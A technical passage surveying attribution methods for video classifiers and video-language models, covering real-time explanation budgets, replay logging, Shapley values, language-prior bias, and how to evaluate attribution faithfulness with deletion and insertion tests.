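| Gradient calculations batched | 62.6 ms per step | 9.8 ms per step |
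| Gradient calculations one at a time | 2,626 ms per step | 444 ms per step |

Batching saved more than scheduling did. Each explanation needs 260 gradient calculations, and the small recurrent network could process them together in little extra time. Batching helps a video model less because memory runs out sooner. Integrated gradients on VideoMamba-M already adds 5.5 GB when processing one clip at a time, so four at once would nearly fill the RTX 4090's 24 GB.

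Scheduling also reduces only the average computing time. A fresh explanation still took 57 ms, and the timings exclude the detector's running time. A system with a deadline has to be fast enough for the steps that trigger a refresh, which may come one after another in a real incident.

The timing rule found most of the important moments. In the simulation, 12 of 13 faults triggered at least one new explanation while they lasted. The first explanation came on average 34 seconds after the start of a temperature fault and 9 seconds after the start of a power fault. On public server data, a simpler rule based only on the score covered every fault on three machines, while the same number of refreshes at regular intervals covered 83%. On a second dataset, the figures were 75% and 53%. These results are good evidence for choosing the moments by the score instead of at regular intervals.

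The cause of a score can change while the score stays steady. If one person leaves a restricted area just as another enters, the alarm score may stay at 0.9 while the old map still highlights the first person. Rajkumar and colleagues acknowledge that their system can miss such changes when the score and the overall input barely move. On video, the input safeguard might also trigger too often, because a passing cloud or a shaking camera alters most of the pixels. A video system should at least compute a new explanation whenever the score crosses the alarm threshold, regardless of the running averages.

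### A camera that must explain one alarm a second

Suppose a system runs VideoMamba-M on the latest 16 frames four times a second and may raise an alarm every second. Detection takes 148 ms of each second, which leaves time for about 23 more forward passes. SWING and mask optimisation can't finish in that time. Even with batching at 1.8 seconds per clip, computing masks for an hour of alarms at that rate would take an hour and 48 minutes, so the queue would keep growing.

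Running the model once with the frames since the previous alarm frozen can separate the effect of new events from that of the window's movement. If the earlier score was 0.30, the frozen clip scores 0.40 and the real one scores 0.80, then the new frames' content accounts for 0.40 of the rise. The other 0.10 comes from the sliding of the window and the added stillness.

Leave-one-out on half-second segments can then show which moments mattered. The segment boundaries should stay fixed in clock time, so that removing a segment hides the same frames in both windows. The eight scores for the earlier window are available from the previous alarm, so only the current window needs eight new passes. Subtracting the old scores from the new ones gives each segment's effect on the change, although leave-one-out scores may not add up to the total. Removing the seven neighbouring pairs in the current window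 helps catch segments that can replace each other. Altogether this takes 16 passes, or 0.59 seconds.

Block-by-block READ, which also shows an operator where to look in the picture, takes 209 ms and brings the total to about 0.95 seconds. That leaves almost no margin, so the system should drop the pairs first. When it misses the deadline, it should show the alarm either without an explanation or with an earlier explanation and that explanation's age.

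### A camera whose alarms are explained afterwards

An analyst without a deadline can compute exact Shapley values for eight segments, which takes 9.5 seconds a run. Repeating them with a second fill-in and with shifted boundaries takes four runs and 38 seconds. A mask search within the most important stretch adds about a minute. Explaining the change as well requires the same runs on the earlier window.

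The analyst may use the frames after the alarm to find out what really happened, but must not feed them to the model. Within the window, later frames can serve as filler, so interpolation and freezing from the future become possible. All of this depends on what the system stored at the time:

| What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The frames as the model received them | Compression or different cropping changes the score |
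| The time of each frame | Gaps in the original input disappear |
| The model version, with its preprocessing, label list and alarm threshold | The analyst explains another model's decision |
| The state or cache before the event | The model starts without its memory |
| The scores, and any explanation shown, with its age | Nobody can check the replay or what the operator saw |

Explaining a decision afterwards requires the exact frames the model received, which can differ from a recording of the scene. If the camera dropped two frames, the model received a ball that jumped 30 pixels, while an archive video sampled at regular intervals may show it moving smoothly. An uncompressed colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels takes 0.15 MB, so storing four frames a second takes 52 GB a day. A system can keep the exact frames around each alarm and delete the rest, as long as the kept frames go back as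 far as the model's memory does.

For a sliding-window model, the stored frames have to cover both windows. For a model that carries a state, the system needs a copy of the state saved before the event and every frame since that copy. If it saves the state once a minute, at four frames per second, the analyst has to replay at most 240 frames to reach any moment. Removal tests can't reach further back than the oldest saved copy.

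The model version matters because, as *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* shows, attributions can become obsolete each time the model changes or the data drift. An update can also cause the change that an operator asks about. If the alarm score on a quiet corridor rises overnight, comparing frames will reveal differences that could be blamed for the rise, even if the new model would have given yesterday's frames the same high score. Running the stored frames through both versions shows whether the update caused the rise. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) proposes explaining such a shift between versions of a language model directly, instead of explaining each version separately and comparing the results.

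Before removing anything, the analyst should replay the stored frames unaltered and compare the result with the logged score. Rounding on different hardware can cause a tiny difference. A difference large enough to matter means that part of the original input, state or model is missing, and the analyst has to find it before explaining the alarm.

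## Attribution when a language model answers questions about a video

A security operator might ask a video-language model where a man left his bag. The model receives both text and frames, and either can influence the answer. The answer is a series of tokens (words or parts of words), so an analyst has to decide which ones to explain. The frame sampler, the software that picks which frames the model receives, may also have discarded most of the recording.

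### Frames that the model never received

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) computed Shapley values for six video-language models that received between 10 and 180 evenly spaced frames. Videos in LVBench, one of their datasets, last 63 minutes on average. Even 180 frames would be 21 seconds apart, so a five-second event has about a one in four chance of appearing in any of them. With 16 frames, the gap is four minutes and the chance is 2%.

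*What Does the Model See?* (Pipal, Vogel and Wack, 2026) distinguishes whether an input retains the necessary information from whether the model uses it, and notes that sixteen frames may miss a brief on-screen prompt. Attribution helps only with the second question. An unsampled frame has no score, not a score of zero, so a timeline of scores should leave that moment blank.

The sampler also complicates removal tests. If an analyst cuts a segment from the video and reruns the system, an evenly spaced sampler picks different frames from the rest of the video, and the answer may change for that reason alone. Replacing the segment's frames after sampling avoids this problem. If the sampler selects frames based on the question, the analyst needs both tests, because the second explains only the language model's part of the decision.

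### Choosing which words to explain

The model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the frames, the question and the tokens before it. For a multiple-choice question, the target score can be the model's score for one letter. For a longer answer, the analyst can keep the original answer fixed and measure how likely the model finds it after each change to the video:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \log p(y_k \mid x, q, y_{<k})$$

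Here $x$ is the set of frames, $q$ is the question, $y_k$ is a token of the answer, $y_{<k}$ is the answer tokens before it, and $K$ is the set of tokens to explain. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of score for models that state when an event happens in a video. It keeps the answer fixed, since a new answer might differ only because the model guessed again.

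The choice of answer tokens to explain can change the result. In "he left it on the bench", the word "bench" probably depends on the video much more than "the" does, so averaging over the whole sentence dilutes the effect. In one model that Jin and colleagues had trained to depend more on the event's frames, the extra dependence was 0.86 nats (units of natural-log probability) on the tags around the answer and 0.79 on the first token inside them, which commits the model to giving a time or declining to answer. It was only 0.07 on the times themselves, so explaining only the times would have missed nearly all of the effect.

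### Sharing credit between video and text

Suppose the question about the bag has five possible answers. With neither video nor text, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2. Text alone raises it to 0.6, because people often leave bags on benches. Video alone leaves it at 0.2, because the input doesn't include the options. Video and text together raise it to 0.9.

Shapley values average each part's effect over the two possible orders. The video adds 0 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so it gets 0.15. The text adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so it gets 0.55. The video's score is half of the 0.3 drop from removing it, because the other half is credited to the text, which the model needs to use the video. This favors text in any test where the model can't answer without seeing the options.

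Pollard and Wray divide the input much more finely, treating each frame as a part, along with each word, number or punctuation mark in the question and answer options. They remove a frame by making it black and a word by replacing it with a blank space. Their target is the model's score for the correct letter. They estimated the values from 5,000 selections of parts per question, and the whole study took about 7,200 GPU hours.

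They used 50 questions from EgoSchema (three-minute first-person videos) and 60 each from HD-EPIC (kitchen videos), MVBench (short general clips) and LVBench. To summarise the results, they divide each part's Shapley value by the largest absolute value for that question, which gives $\hat\varphi_i$. Modality contribution is the share of the total that belongs to the video, the question or the answers. For video, it is

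$$\text{MC}_V = \frac{\sum_{i \in V} |\hat\varphi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\hat\varphi_i|}$$

Per-feature contribution compares averages instead of totals:

$$\text{PFC}_V = \frac{M_V}{M_V + M_Q + M_A}, \qquad M_V = \frac{1}{n_V} \sum_{i \in V} |\hat\varphi_i|$$

$V$ is the set of frames and $n_V$ is their number. $M_Q$ and $M_A$ are the same kind of average for the question and the answer options. These are the results on EgoSchema, where guessing would score 20%:

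| Model | Frames | Modality contribution of video | Per-feature contribution of video | Accuracy | Accuracy with all frames black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 20% | 20% |
| InternVideo | 10 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 36% | 22% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 56% | 38% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 72% | 46% |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 48% | 38% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 70% | 44% |

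The answer options received 56% to 75% of the total in the last four models. Blanking out the question changed accuracy on EgoSchema by at most 6 points in either direction, or three questions out of 50. Pollard and Wray conclude that the models under-use video and that multiple-choice questions mostly test whether a model can rule out the wrong options.

### Do these models under-use video?

Per-feature contribution is poor evidence for that conclusion because it falls as the number of frames rises. EgoSchema questions average 24 words and their answer options 109. If video, question and answers each contributed exactly a third of the total, the per-feature contribution of video would be 0.67 with 10 frames and 0.10 with 180. VideoLLaMA3's 0.14 is therefore slightly above what equal shares would give. The balanced value for per-feature contribution depends on how many frames and words there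 are, although Pollard and Wray treat a third as the balanced value for both measures.

Modality contribution doesn't have this problem, but it adds up absolute values, so sampling errors accumulate instead of cancelling out, and a model with many frames can get a substantial total from noise. Pollard and Wray chose 5,000 selections after measuring the error on FrozenBiLM, which has only ten frames. For an average EgoSchema question, VideoLLaMA3 has about 313 parts. If adding them in one order takes 313 runs, 5,000 selections cover only about 16 orders.

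VideoLLaMA3 is the main exception to the low video contributions, with 0.30 on EgoSchema and 0.36 on HD-EPIC. Its 180 input frames may partly explain this, but LongVA received 128 frames and its video contributions were only 0.12 and 0.18.

The black frames add further uncertainty. On average, half of the frames in a sampled selection are black, so the model receives a flickering video unlike its training data. Blanking out a word disturbs the input differently, and no one knows how to put the two disturbances on the same scale. Freezing frames instead of blacking them out might shift the balance between frames and words in either direction.

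Hiding the whole video is a simpler test, though it also uses black frames. It lowered VideoLLaMA3's score on EgoSchema by 26 points, more than half of its lead over guessing. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the text is enough to answer many of these questions and that single frames rarely have a large measured effect, but it doesn't show that the stronger models ignore video.

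The result also depends on how the questions are written. When Pollard and Wray added ten wrong options to each EgoSchema question, hiding the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's score by 40 points instead of 26. On LVBench, the same change reduced the loss from 20 points to 15. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) goes further by replacing the text options with pictures, and finds significant weaknesses in frontier models.

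One HD-EPIC question was about the Jack of Spades. None of VideoLLaMA3's 16 highest-scoring frames showed the card. The sampler had included a frame that did, but that frame's score was close to zero. Pollard and Wray take this as further evidence that relevant frames don't necessarily guide the model. That may be true, but the score could also be close to zero because the text alone had determined the model's answer or because the estimate was too noisy to detect a single frame's effect. Replacing the card with a different one in only that frame would test whether the model had used the card.

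They also asked Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to rank the frames by importance for answering each question. For most questions, its ranking barely correlated with the Shapley ranking. Noise in hundreds of tiny scores would produce the same result. Gemini's ranking also reflects which frames seem relevant, and these may differ from the frames the tested model used.

### Answers that come from the text

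A language prior is a model's tendency to give the answer that the words alone make likely. On *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about care videos, six of twelve models scored highest with no frames. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 83.6% of the questions correctly from the text alone, and its best score with frames was 1.8 points lower.

A model that can answer from the text may still be able to use the video. For 483 of the 661 questions in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), at least one of ten models answered correctly without the video. On the remaining 178, the models still scored between 75.3% and 97.2% with the video. A text-only test therefore shows which questions are poor evidence of video use, but it provides little evidence about the model's ability to see.

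Models can also use frames without using their order. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 105 questions about simulated collisions. The model scored 17.1% without frames, 37.1% with frames in order and 40.0% with frames shuffled. Across that study's models and tests, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for the advantage of the correct order included zero. By contrast, *TimeBlind* (2026) uses questions that do require the correct order. GPT-5 scored close to chance on them when given shuffled frames, a single frame or no video.

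Training for accuracy can strengthen the prior. Jin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B completely black videos and asked when an event happened. The model gave a time for 12% of the questions before fine-tuning on 2,400 examples and for 78% afterward. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports that when models don't detect that a video is blank, they mostly answer based on what sounds plausible.

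Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, use Shapley values to measure the pull of the prior on each answer. Their score doesn't need to know the right answer. It measures how far a set of parts $S$ moves the model towards the answer it would give from text alone:

$$v(S) = \text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_{\emptyset}) - \text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_S)$$

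KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here, $p_{\text{text}}$ is the model's distribution over answers without the image, $p_S$ is its distribution with only the parts in $S$, and $p_\emptyset$ is its distribution with no parts. A part with a positive value moves the model towards the text-only answer. The final score, LPB (language prior bias), is the average value of the text parts, reduced when the image parts move the model away from that answer. Keeping the sign improves on Pollard and Wray's absolute values, which can't show the direction of a part's influence.

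LPB measures how close an answer is to the one the model would give from the text alone. On pictures that contradict common sense, such as a banana that isn't yellow, accuracy fell from 96% in the tenth of answers with the lowest LPB to 15% in the tenth with the highest. These pictures are designed to make the text-only answer wrong, so LPB is bound to predict errors on them. Overall, a wrong answer had a higher LPB than a right one 83.5% of the time. For Qwen3-VL-8B on two sets of ordinary photographs, the figure was only about 63%, where 50% is chance.

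Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the Shapley values. The network takes 0.13 seconds per question, compared with 23 seconds for kernel SHAP with 1,500 runs. They tested nine models, all on still images, and left video to future work.

### Searching for the evidence behind a word

Other recent methods search for the regions that support particular words. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes EAGLE, which builds a set of image regions one at a time. Each step adds the region that most increases the sum of two quantities: the probability of the chosen tokens when the model is given only the set, and the drop in their probability when it is given everything else. EAGLE then tracks each token's probability as the set grows. If the probability of "bench" rises sharply, the word depends on the picture, but if it hardly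 changes, the word probably came from the text.

EAGLE's search takes $n(n+1)/2$ evaluations for $n$ regions, so treating each of 180 frames as a region would require 16,290. EAGLE took 436 seconds to explain one image caption from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used 18 GB of memory, while a gradient-based method took 22 seconds and used 47 GB. EAGLE also had a higher insertion score (0.70 against 0.56), but its search optimises nearly the same quantity that this test measures.

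*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, which searches for the best set of regions of a fixed size. It draws random sets, keeps the ones with the highest scores, and makes the regions in those sets more likely to be drawn in the next round. The computation it needs depends on the number of draws, not the number of regions, which would help with long videos. When a model wrongly reported seeing an object, changing the image with a single TRACE mask corrected 94% to 96% of the answers. These were yes-or-no questions, so any change that flipped the answer counted as a correction.

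Both teams tested their methods only on images. On video, a search over scattered frames would also have to handle the false motion created by removing frames. Pollard and Wray tested their attribution method on video, as did Jin and colleagues.

### Asking the model which moments it used

Asking the model which moments it relied on takes much less computing time. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested whether such reports match behaviour. They gave ten models part of an input, such as a film's plot summary without its poster, and asked each what it would answer if it had the rest. Then they supplied the missing part and compared the new answer with the prediction.

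Four tasks, ten models and two ways of withholding an input gave 80 comparisons. In 78 of them, answers changed more often than the models had predicted, and in the other two no answers changed. On the film task, the median model predicted a change for 9.6% of films, but its answer changed for 70.1%. Warnings that the input was insufficient were usually right, but models gave them for a median of only 13.9% of the films where the missing part changed their answer.

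One task used photographs from six car cameras, divided into two sets of three, with only one set showing the evidence. When a model's report credited a single set, that set was the right one 97.3% of the time. The same models predicted that seeing the other cameras' photographs would change 1.8% of their answers, but 28.7% changed. The test had only 55 questions, but it suggests that a model can identify the relevant evidence without accurately predicting how much its answer depends on it.

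Asking for a report also changed the answers, lowering performance by a median of 3.6 points in the eight open-weight models (those whose weights are public). An analyst should therefore ask for the report in a separate run. Javadov and colleagues used still images and text, so their figures don't measure how well a model reports the moments it used in a video.

Written reasoning about video can contradict the final answer. Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2025), in *Video-R2*, looked at correctly answered questions from eleven video benchmarks and counted how often the model's reasoning reached the same answer as its final output:

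| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy | Reasoning agrees with answer |
|---|---|---|
| None, but prompted to reason | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Fine-tuned on worked examples | 48.9% | 96.8% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers | 52.3% | 76.8% |
| Also rewarded for accurate, consistent timestamps (Video-R2) | 53.0% | 81.6% |

Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy but made the model's reasoning less consistent with its answers. In the final model, nearly one correct answer in five still contradicts the reasoning that precedes it. High agreement doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful, because a model can guess from the text and then describe the video in a way that fits its guess.

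The study's second measure, the video attention score, is another language model's rating of how much the reasoning refers to visual evidence. Maaz and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not verify that the model relied on that evidence. They report that rewarding accurate timestamps raised the score from 61.5 to 69.9, but the separate results for the eleven benchmarks imply a starting score of about 68, which would make the gain about 2 points instead of 8.4.

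*MiniVer-V* (2026), a paper on verifying claims made in short videos, calls a verdict faithful if the evidence the model selected overlaps with what human annotators marked. A model could pass this test by guessing the answer and then citing the right moment, so passing doesn't show that the cited moment drove the answer.

Removing the cited moment directly tests whether the answer depends on it, but the test needs a control. Jin and colleagues black out the event's frames, then the same number of frames elsewhere in the video, and compare how much each change lowers the likelihood of a fixed answer. When they trained a model with the sole objective of losing confidence without the event's frames, it learned to lose confidence after any edit. Blacking out irrelevant frames then had about two thirds of the effect of blacking out the event.

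The same comparison shows that a language model can depend heavily on a particular moment. With untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blacking out the event resulted in 69% fewer correct answers than blacking out other frames. These questions ask when something happens, which can rarely be inferred from the text.

### A procedure for one answer

1. Save the frames that the sampler selected, with their times. If none of them shows the event in question, sample that part of the video more densely and ask again, since no attribution of the original answer can point to it.
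2. Fix the answer and choose the tokens that carry it. Use their log-likelihood as the target score, or the difference from the best alternative answer.
3. Run the model without the video. If the answer remains just as likely, the text is enough to explain it. To find out whether the model uses the video at all, show it a similar video for which a different answer is correct.
4. Shuffle the sampled frames several times, and record whether their position codes or timestamps moved with them. If the score hardly changes, don't describe the answer as based on a sequence of events.
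5. In a separate run, ask the model which moments it used. Replace those frames, then the same number elsewhere, and repeat both tests with a second fill-in. If the score drops by 0.9 without the cited frames and by 0.8 without the others, the citation has little support. If neither drop is large, look for other frames that show the same thing and remove them together with the cited ones.
6. Compute Shapley values with the whole video, the question and the answer options as three parts. This takes only eight runs, and adding frames doesn't automatically shrink the video's share.
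7. Keep the text intact and divide the sampled frames into about eight segments to find out which moments mattered. If the highest-scoring segment isn't the one the model cited, report both and don't present the model's own account as the explanation.

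## Testing whether an attribution is right

When two explanations of the same decision point to different moments, nobody can look up which one is right. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heatmaps for images, explains that the correct explanation depends on what the network learned, which may differ sharply from what a person would look for. Analysts therefore test an attribution indirectly, usually by changing the video in the way the attribution suggests and checking whether the model's output responds as expected.

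### Four measures, worked out by hand

To compute deletion AUC, the analyst removes evidence, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures the area under the curve of the target score. A good ranking gives a low value. For insertion AUC, the analyst adds the evidence back in the same order, so a good ranking gives a high value.

Vasu and colleagues also use two measures that don't involve a curve. F+ (preserved prediction) is the share of clips whose predicted label stays the same when the model receives only the evidence a mask selected. F− (changed prediction) is the share whose predicted label changes when the model receives only what the mask left out. Higher is better for both.

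In the plate clip with its first frame duplicated, frames 1a and 1b both show the plate above the table, frame 2 shows a blurred arm, and frame 3 shows the plate on the table. Shapley values rank frame 3 first, then the two copies, then frame 2. The table compares that ranking with one that follows the video's order.

| Frames removed | None | One | Two | Three | All | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
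| Shapley order (3, 1a, 1b, 2) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Video order (1a, 1b, 2, 3) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.475 |

The area is the average height of the curve over its four steps. For the Shapley order, the heights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the area is 0.30.

Leave-one-out gives both copies of frame 1 a score of zero, so it ranks the frames 3, 2, 1a, 1b, which puts a blurred arm above the plate. Its deletion AUC is still 0.30, the same as the Shapley order's, because the model's score is low once frame 3 is removed, whichever frame is removed next. Insertion AUC separates the two rankings, at 0.575 for the Shapley order and 0.475 for leave-one-out. The Shapley order does better because it starts with frame 3 and one copy of frame 1, which are enough to raise the model's score to 0.8.

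Suppose the label needs a score above 0.5, and each method selects its top two frames. The Shapley selection keeps the label and the leftover frames lose it, so the selection passes both F+ and F−. The leave-one-out selection scores 0.3 and fails F+, but it passes F− because the two leftover copies score only 0.2. Passing one test therefore doesn't imply passing the other. A mask that selected the whole clip would do almost perfectly on both, so neither result is very informative without the size of the mask.

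### How mask size affects the scores

A mask of zeros and ones ranks only the evidence it selects, and the rest of the clip comes back in arbitrary order. Vasu and colleagues argue that this gives larger masks an advantage on insertion AUC. For two masks that cover fractions $a_1 < a_2$ of the clip, with the smaller inside the larger, they derive

$$\text{AUC}_2 - \text{AUC}_1 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,(a_2 - a_1)^2$$

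Here $\sigma$ is the lowest slope of the larger mask's curve between $a_1$ and $a_2$. Suppose the masks cover 10% and 60% of the clip and the slope is 0.5. The smaller mask's curve goes flat at 10%, while the larger mask's curve keeps climbing and is 0.25 higher by 60%. The triangle between them has an area of $\tfrac12 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$. The larger mask's curve stays higher after that, so the full gap in area is at least 0.0625.

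The proof's assumptions are hard to reconcile, so its formula is better treated as an illustration than as a guarantee. One assumption is that nothing outside a mask affects the score until the last pixel is restored. If that holds for the smaller mask, the extra area in the larger one should contain no evidence, yet the bound depends on that area steadily raising the score.

They also prove that deletion AUC doesn't depend on mask size when one mask contains the other, both rank their shared evidence identically, and removing the smaller mask lowers the score to that of a fully blurred clip. The two tests then remove the same pixels in the same order until the score reaches that level, so the curves can't differ. But if the plate goes down twice and the smaller mask covers only one descent, removing that mask doesn't lower the score that far. The proof also assumes that a clip with only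 some pixels removed never scores below the fully blurred one, but it easily might.

Vasu and colleagues acknowledge that no real method meets these conditions, and they ran an experiment without them. They grew artificial masks from 5% to 60% of the clip while keeping precision fixed, where precision is the share of selected positions taken from a gradient ranking rather than chosen at random.

| Precision | Insertion AUC, 5% → 60% | Change | Deletion AUC, 5% → 60% | Change |
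|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.282 → 0.328 | +16% | 0.268 → 0.236 | −12% |
| 50% | 0.303 → 0.444 | +47% | 0.252 → 0.224 | −11% |
| 90% | 0.314 → 0.505 | +61% | 0.242 → 0.218 | −10% |

A lower deletion score is better, so larger masks did better on both deletion and insertion. For precise masks, the gain on deletion was much smaller than the gain on insertion, but for imprecise masks it was nearly as large. Some of the gain is legitimate, because a larger mask puts more of the clip in an informative order. Comparing masks of equal size removes the effect of size.

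### Does deletion measure evidence or damage?

Vasu and colleagues use deletion AUC as their main measure, but Li and colleagues rejected it after finding that random maps beat Grad-CAM on deletion. In one example, they deleted the 20% of pixels that each map ranked highest. The clip with random patches missing was easier for a person to recognise, but the network gave it the lower score, apparently because scattered holes disrupt a network wherever they fall.

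They then measured how reliable the measures themselves were. They assumed that a reasonable method should beat a random map, and that a sound measure should rank a group of methods in a similar order on every clip. Their reliability score is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q\, \rho_{pq}}{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q}$$

where $\rho_{pq}$ is the rank correlation between the methods' results on clips $p$ and $q$, and $w_p$ is the share of methods that beat a random map on clip $p$. With five attribution methods, deletion AUC was far less reliable than insertion AUC. Deleting regions of similar colour instead of square patches helped only slightly.

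Insertion AUC also separated real methods from random maps. For R(2+1)D on the UCF101 subset, a random map scored 0.21 and the weakest method scored 0.53. For the recurrent network on Something-Something V2, random maps scored 0.12 and all ten methods scored between 0.20 and 0.25, so the measure barely distinguished the methods from each other.

A high $\alpha$ shows that a measure is consistent, but not that it is right. A measure that always preferred smooth maps would be very consistent, and Li and colleagues observed that methods with smooth, continuous maps do tend to score higher on insertion. The weights also hide some failures. If a random map beats every method on a clip, that clip gets a weight of zero, so it doesn't count against the measure.

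The two teams also removed evidence differently. Li and colleagues filled the holes with the average of the training data, while Vasu and colleagues blurred pixels and froze frames, which probably does less damage. Neither result shows which measure is better when the holes are filled the other team's way. Gaya-Morey and colleagues recommend measuring how increasing amounts of random removal affect the model and taking this into account. The random holes should have the same size and shape as the method's, since scattered pixels and large patches cause different damage.

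### Tests that share a method's assumptions

Gaya-Morey et al. and Vasu et al. each used the same fill-ins to produce their explanations and to score them. Vasu et al. also tuned their search to do well on deletion and insertion AUC, though on separate clips.

A deletion test that uses the same fill-in as the attribution method can confirm the method's mistakes. Suppose freezing the middle of a clip lowers the score by 0.5, and 0.3 of that comes from the jump that freezing creates. A search based on freezing will select the middle partly because of the jump, and a deletion test based on freezing will then find the full drop of 0.5. A fill-in that creates no jump would reveal the jump's contribution. When two methods use different fill-ins, an analyst should run the test with each of them and with one that neither method used. If one method's lead disappears under another fill-in, that lead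 is weak evidence about the model.

Removing segments all at once causes another problem when some of them count against the label, because opposing effects cancel. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) shows this for sensor and medical data. Suppose removing one segment lowers the score by 0.3, removing another raises it by 0.3, and removing either of two minor segments lowers it by 0.05. A perfect ranking puts the two strong segments first, but removing both leaves the score unchanged. A poor ranking that puts the minor segments first looks better, because removing both lowers the score by 0.10.

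Their cumulative prediction difference (CPD) removes one point at a time, starting with the largest effect in either direction, and adds up the changes:

$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \rVert_1$$

Here $x_k$ is the input without its $k$ highest-ranked points, $F$ is the list of class probabilities, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. If we count only the change in the target score, the perfect ranking now gets 0.6 and the poor one still gets 0.10.

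The choice of measure reversed a comparison of two rankings on hospital records. When Jang and colleagues ranked points by signed integrated gradients, removing the top 10% together changed 14.5% of predictions, compared with only 2.6% when they ranked points by absolute value. Under CPD, the absolute-value ranking scored better, at 0.342 to 0.248.

Jang and colleagues warn that a method can inflate its CPD by alternating supporting and opposing points. Every fluctuation in the score also adds to the total, so on video the effects of the jumps and flashes from each removal would accumulate. For a few frames, it is simpler to test the supporting and opposing groups separately. Removing the supporting frames should lower the score, and removing the opposing frames should raise it.

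### When methods and measures disagree

Price and Damen compared the frame scores from three attribution methods on TRN, which relates frames to one another, and TSN, which only averages them. These are the correlations between the methods:

| Methods compared | TRN | TSN |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Shapley values and Grad-CAM | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.82 |

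The difference between the models makes sense. If a model only adds up each frame's contribution, a frame's effect doesn't depend on which others are present, so different methods should give similar scores. When frames work in combination, each method uses its own rule to divide their joint effect among them. Methods are therefore most likely to disagree on models that use time, which are the models an auditor most needs to understand.

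In a clip of someone closing a cupboard, Shapley values highlighted the first frame, with the door open, and the frame in which the door had just closed. The other two methods highlighted only the first frame, and Grad-CAM scored the closing frame as slight evidence against the label. Their agreement doesn't show that the Shapley values are wrong, because both methods rely on gradients and can make the same error. Running the model without the disputed frame gives better evidence of whether that frame affected the decision.

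The best method can also depend on the measure. In Gaya-Morey and colleagues' comparison, LIME did best on deletion and insertion, but RISE did best on average drop, which weakens each region in proportion to its irrelevance on the map and records the fall in the score. A map that marked everything as fully relevant would leave the clip unchanged and get a perfect result. Leave-one-out did best for one network at finding the person in the picture, with 43% against 33% for the runners-up, a lead of three clips out of 30.

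Comparing methods clip by clip guards against such accidents. When Vasu and colleagues did this on Something-Something, their method's apparent lead over extremal perturbation in appearance deletion AUC shrank from 0.03 to 0.002, which could easily be chance.

### A faithful map can look wrong

Many papers also check whether a map matches the regions people marked. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside a hand-drawn box around the person or object. Li and colleagues' method hit the box in 56% of UCF101 clips with R(2+1)D, but in only 9% of kitchen clips, where the objects were small, the camera moved fast and the boxes were inaccurate.

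A hit shows that the map agrees with the annotator, not that it is faithful to the model. Gaya-Morey and colleagues give the example of a clip labelled "cricket bowling", in which several methods highlighted the wicket. The wicket lies outside the box around the bowler, so the pointing game counts a miss. As with the heatmap of the tennis court, the map is right if the classifier used the wicket. A faithful map of a model that uses a shortcut should look wrong to a person, and a method that always produced sensible-looking maps would hide the shortcut.

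The two kinds of test are most useful together:

| | Map matches the annotation | Map misses the annotation |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes removal tests** | The model probably uses the expected evidence | Possible shortcut, or useful evidence that the annotator didn't mark |
| **Fails removal tests** | The map looks right but doesn't explain the decision | The map is no use for either purpose |

Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that annotation tests are better suited to comparing networks than to comparing explanation methods. An attribution that is intuitive or concentrated in a small part of the clip is easier to read, but it can still point to the wrong frames. Wijayasingha presents keyframe attributions as more intuitive than scores for single frames, and Trędowicz and colleagues measure how concentrated an attribution is.

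### Randomised weights and content-free rankings

A map that explains a model should change substantially when the model loses what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested this on image networks, first by replacing the trained weights with random values and then, separately, by retraining the network on shuffled labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, so its maps depend largely on the picture rather than on what the model learned.

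That failure also casts doubt on deletion scores. When Hartley and colleagues compared methods on video, guided backpropagation had by far the best deletion AUC. A method can apparently find pixels whose removal disrupts a network's prediction without showing much about what the network learned.

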